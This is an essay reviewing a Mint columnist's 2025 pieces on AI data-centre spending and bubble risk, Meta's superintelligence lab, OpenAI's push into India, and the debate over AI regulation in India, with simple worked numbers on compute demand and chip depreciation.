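On 1 April 2025 Pai called data centres the "picks and shovels" of the generative AI gold rush. Meta had a $40 billion plan, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were also spending billions on buildings full of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The case for this spending is that better AI needs more data and computing power. Pai cited doubters who wondered whether the companies were preparing for "a compute-heavy world that may never arrive". He also quoted Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had said the week before that he could see the beginning of "some kind of bubble". Tsai knows the business well, but he is not a neutral judge of the American companies' budgets, because Alibaba competes with them in cloud computing.

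Whether that world arrives depends on two quantities that move in opposite directions:

$$\text{computing needed} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{computing per task}$$

Better chips and software reduce the computing that each task takes, while new users and new uses increase the number of tasks. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing today and builds capacity for 400. If the number of tasks grows twelvefold while the computing per task falls to a quarter, it needs 300 units and a quarter of its capacity sits idle. If the number of tasks grows twentyfold, it needs 500 and has built too little. Reducing the computing per task can also increase the number of tasks, because people use AI more when it gets cheaper. An AI agent that takes fifty steps to handle one request can quickly use up a large saving in computing.

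Idle capacity is expensive because chips age fast. Suppose $24 billion of a $40 billion programme goes on chips that last five years, and $16 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The company loses $5.6 billion in value every year, before it pays for electricity or staff. If a quarter of the capacity is idle, $1.4 billion of that annual loss is wasted.

The companies did not slow down after Pai's column. By December 2025 Meta planned to spend $72 billion that year and Alphabet $91 billion to $93 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI infrastructure spending boom* (2025). Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of AI-related investment between 2025 and 2028, or about $725 billion a year. These figures show that the executives disagreed with the sceptics, but not that they were right, because spending also rises during a bubble. A better test would be whether the data centres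 are busy and whether customers pay enough to replace the chips when they wear out.

Nineteen months after Pai's column, *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow*, a November 2026 opinion article in Hindustan Times, gave a somewhat different reason for worry. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources, but using the finished model doesn't require repeating that investment. Once AI is cheap enough to own and run, customers have less reason to rent it. On this view, the big companies' data centres could lose money even if the world needed plenty of computing, because the work would happen on machines the companies don't own.

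But whatever makes AI cheaper to own also tends to make it cheaper to rent. Suppose a hospital pays $80,000 a year for rented AI and could run a good enough model itself for $60,000. Owning is cheaper only until the rental price falls by a quarter. The hospital's machines would also stand idle at night, while a data centre can sell its night hours to customers in other time zones. Owning probably suits customers with steady workloads or very private data, and it's hard to say how much of the market they make up.

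The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) examines who is taking the financial risk and what will remain when the cycle ends, rather than whether AI is a bubble. Meta's shareholders lose if it spends advertising profits on a useless data centre, and its lenders may lose too if it borrows the money. Buildings and power lines would remain useful for decades, but the chips would not. One of the paper's recommendations for India is that government contracts should let departments take their data elsewhere and use more than one supplier, in case only a few AI companies survive. Pai was for years an adviser on outsourcing contracts, and such advisers worry about much the same thing.

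Other writers at Mint were more concerned that India had too few data centres. Three weeks after Pai's column, Rahul Matthan, a lawyer with a regular column in the paper, put India's operational capacity at about 1.25 gigawatts in *Let modern geothermal energy power our AI ambitions* (2025). He argued that a country with digital ambitions must have enough capacity, and he wanted geothermal plants, which draw on heat from underground, because they could be built faster than nuclear ones. The government has since moved in his direction, at least on capacity. The Union Budget gave data centres a 21-year tax holiday, according to NDTV's *Why AI Is Also A Story About Energy* (2026).

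Pai and Matthan could both be right, since American companies may build too much capacity while India has too little. A glut in America would weaken Matthan's case somewhat because Indian companies could rent the spare capacity cheaply, though not for work that has to stay in India for legal or security reasons. Pai's own view of AI's energy costs is not established.

### Meta tries to leapfrog its rivals

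Meta was also spending heavily on people. In June 2025 it announced a campaign costing nearly $15 billion, recruited Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and set up a "superintelligence" laboratory under its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Pai (2025) called this a "philosophical recalibration" in *Meta is going all out to win the 'superintelligence' race* (24 June). He thought Meta wanted to overtake OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He was writing about superintelligence as a corporate strategy, not about its dangers.

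Fortune (2025) had been cooler two weeks earlier, describing the laboratory as a "bold bid for relevance" by a company that had lost ground and was far from certain to succeed. It also called superintelligence "ill-defined" and noted that leading AI companies increasingly used the pursuit of it to attract talent. Recruitment seems a more likely explanation for the name than a change of philosophy, because a company that has fallen behind finds it hard to hire the best researchers by promising them a chance to catch up.

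Meta has not leapfrogged anyone so far. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This counts against Meta's plan more than against Pai, who called it a "gambit" and so allowed that it might fail. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who suspected him of vanity could do little except sell their shares. Vanity is one of the motives Pai mentions in his later column on agency costs.

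The June column fits reasonably well with the one from April. According to the summary line above the April column, the technology giants "may be making the wrong bet" on what will give them an edge. If computing power doesn't give a company a lasting edge, because rivals can buy the same chips, then unusually good researchers might. But rivals can hire researchers too, and researchers can resign. Meta spent more on both researchers and computing power.

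### What OpenAI gets from India

Pai's third column in this group, from 2 September 2025, was about OpenAI's search for users. Pai noted that India has nearly 800 million people online, second only to China, and that unlike China it lets foreign services compete openly. Several of its languages have tens of millions of speakers. Users often mix these languages, and they argue with the chatbot and correct it. He concluded that India was a "natural test-bed" that could push OpenAI's models to adapt.

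A user in Chennai might ask a question in a mixture of Tamil and English, get a confused answer and reply that she meant something else. OpenAI could treat her reply as a sign that the first answer failed and, if it has permission to use such conversations, train later models on many thousands of them. The corrections are only useful if OpenAI can tell good ones from bad ones, because some users dispute correct answers.

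Pai's argument looked stronger three months later. Mint's *India to define how AI works in real world* (2025) reports that Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI's chief technology officer for business applications, expected India to provide a significant share of the world's "usage cues" over the following year. He was speaking at an Indian newspaper's conference, so some flattery was likely. OpenAI's pricing is better evidence. By then the company was giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its ₹399-a-month plan. It gave up ₹4,788 for every user who would otherwise have paid for the full year, so it evidently wanted something from India more than subscription fees.

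That something may have been market share. Jio, a large Indian telecom company, was bundling Google's AI tools into its data plans, and its rival Airtel had partnered with the AI search company Perplexity. A company whose competitors give their products away may have to do the same, whether or not it learns anything from the users. Both this explanation and Pai's could be true, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered.

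OpenAI has since treated India as more than a place to test chatbots. It has announced plans for new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru and more than 100,000 licences for educational institutions. TCS, whose layoffs had prompted Pai's gloomiest column on Indian IT, became the first organisation outside the United States to join OpenAI's AI skills certification programme.

Sivanandh (2025), in another Mint column, *Big Tech meets Big Telecom*, warned that bundles of cheap AI and telecom service, like Jio's, create "a new architecture of power, data flow and risk" that existing rules don't fit. The AI company gets a vast number of users at once, and the telecom company gets customers who are less likely to leave. Pai treated India's openness as an attraction for OpenAI, while Sivanandh asked what Indians give up in return. That question matters more if their conversations are as valuable as Pai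 believed.

### The argument over rules

Pai's remark that India has no "Great Firewalls or mandated domestic clones" is about as close as he comes to a statement on policy. He plainly thinks this openness makes India useful to OpenAI, but the remark doesn't show whether he would regulate OpenAI once it arrives. His idea that Indian IT firms should sell oversight of AI doesn't show whether he wants regulation either, because clients can ask for audits in a contract without any new law.

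Matthan, who has also written about regulation in Mint, favours light supervision. When India's IT ministry released a report on regulating AI, he wrote that it leaned too heavily on principles from the "Global North", the richer countries. Those countries balance risk against reward to suit their own stage of development, and he feared that copying them would hold back India's AI industry. A rich country can perhaps give up some growth for safety more easily than a poor one. But the harm may be worse in a poor country, where a family that loses its savings to an AI-assisted fraud has less to fall back on.

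Another Mint column expressed unease about governments becoming reluctant to regulate AI. The columnist had interviewed Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister wanted the country to be the home of AI safety regulation. Sunak now thought it right "not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. When asked what would happen if the companies changed their minds, he said things hadn't reached that point. This is a weak answer, because a government that waits until then may need a year or two to pass a law.

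Large companies may also be asking for regulation because it would hurt their rivals. Mint's *How to govern the AI industry must be accorded high priority* compares the big AI companies to the established telecom companies of twenty years earlier, which spread fear to keep newcomers out, and points out that OpenAI and Google could simply stop developing products they think are dangerous. A ₹5 crore audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of ₹10,000 crore, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with sales of ₹20 crore. Still, a company that stops alone leaves the market to its competitors, so it might sincerely want a rule that stops everyone. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on start-ups by applying the strictest rules only to the largest models.

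India chose a light approach at first. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) have seven principles, or "sutras", including "Innovation over Restraint". The government planned to adapt existing laws instead of writing one for AI. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) welcomed this approach as pragmatic and said the results would show whether India needed a separate AI law.

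Opinion began to shift toward legislation in 2026. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that officials were hinting at a law specifically for AI around the middle of the year. In September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies. EU lawmakers, by contrast, had in May postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. In *World’s Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten*, Rai (2026) took the delay as a sign that India may be right to train and equip its regulators before it passes a full statute.

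Pai's view of such a law is hard to guess from his business interests. If it required companies to have their AI systems audited, Indian IT firms would gain customers for the kind of oversight he wants them to sell, but the start-ups he invests in would have to pay for the audits.
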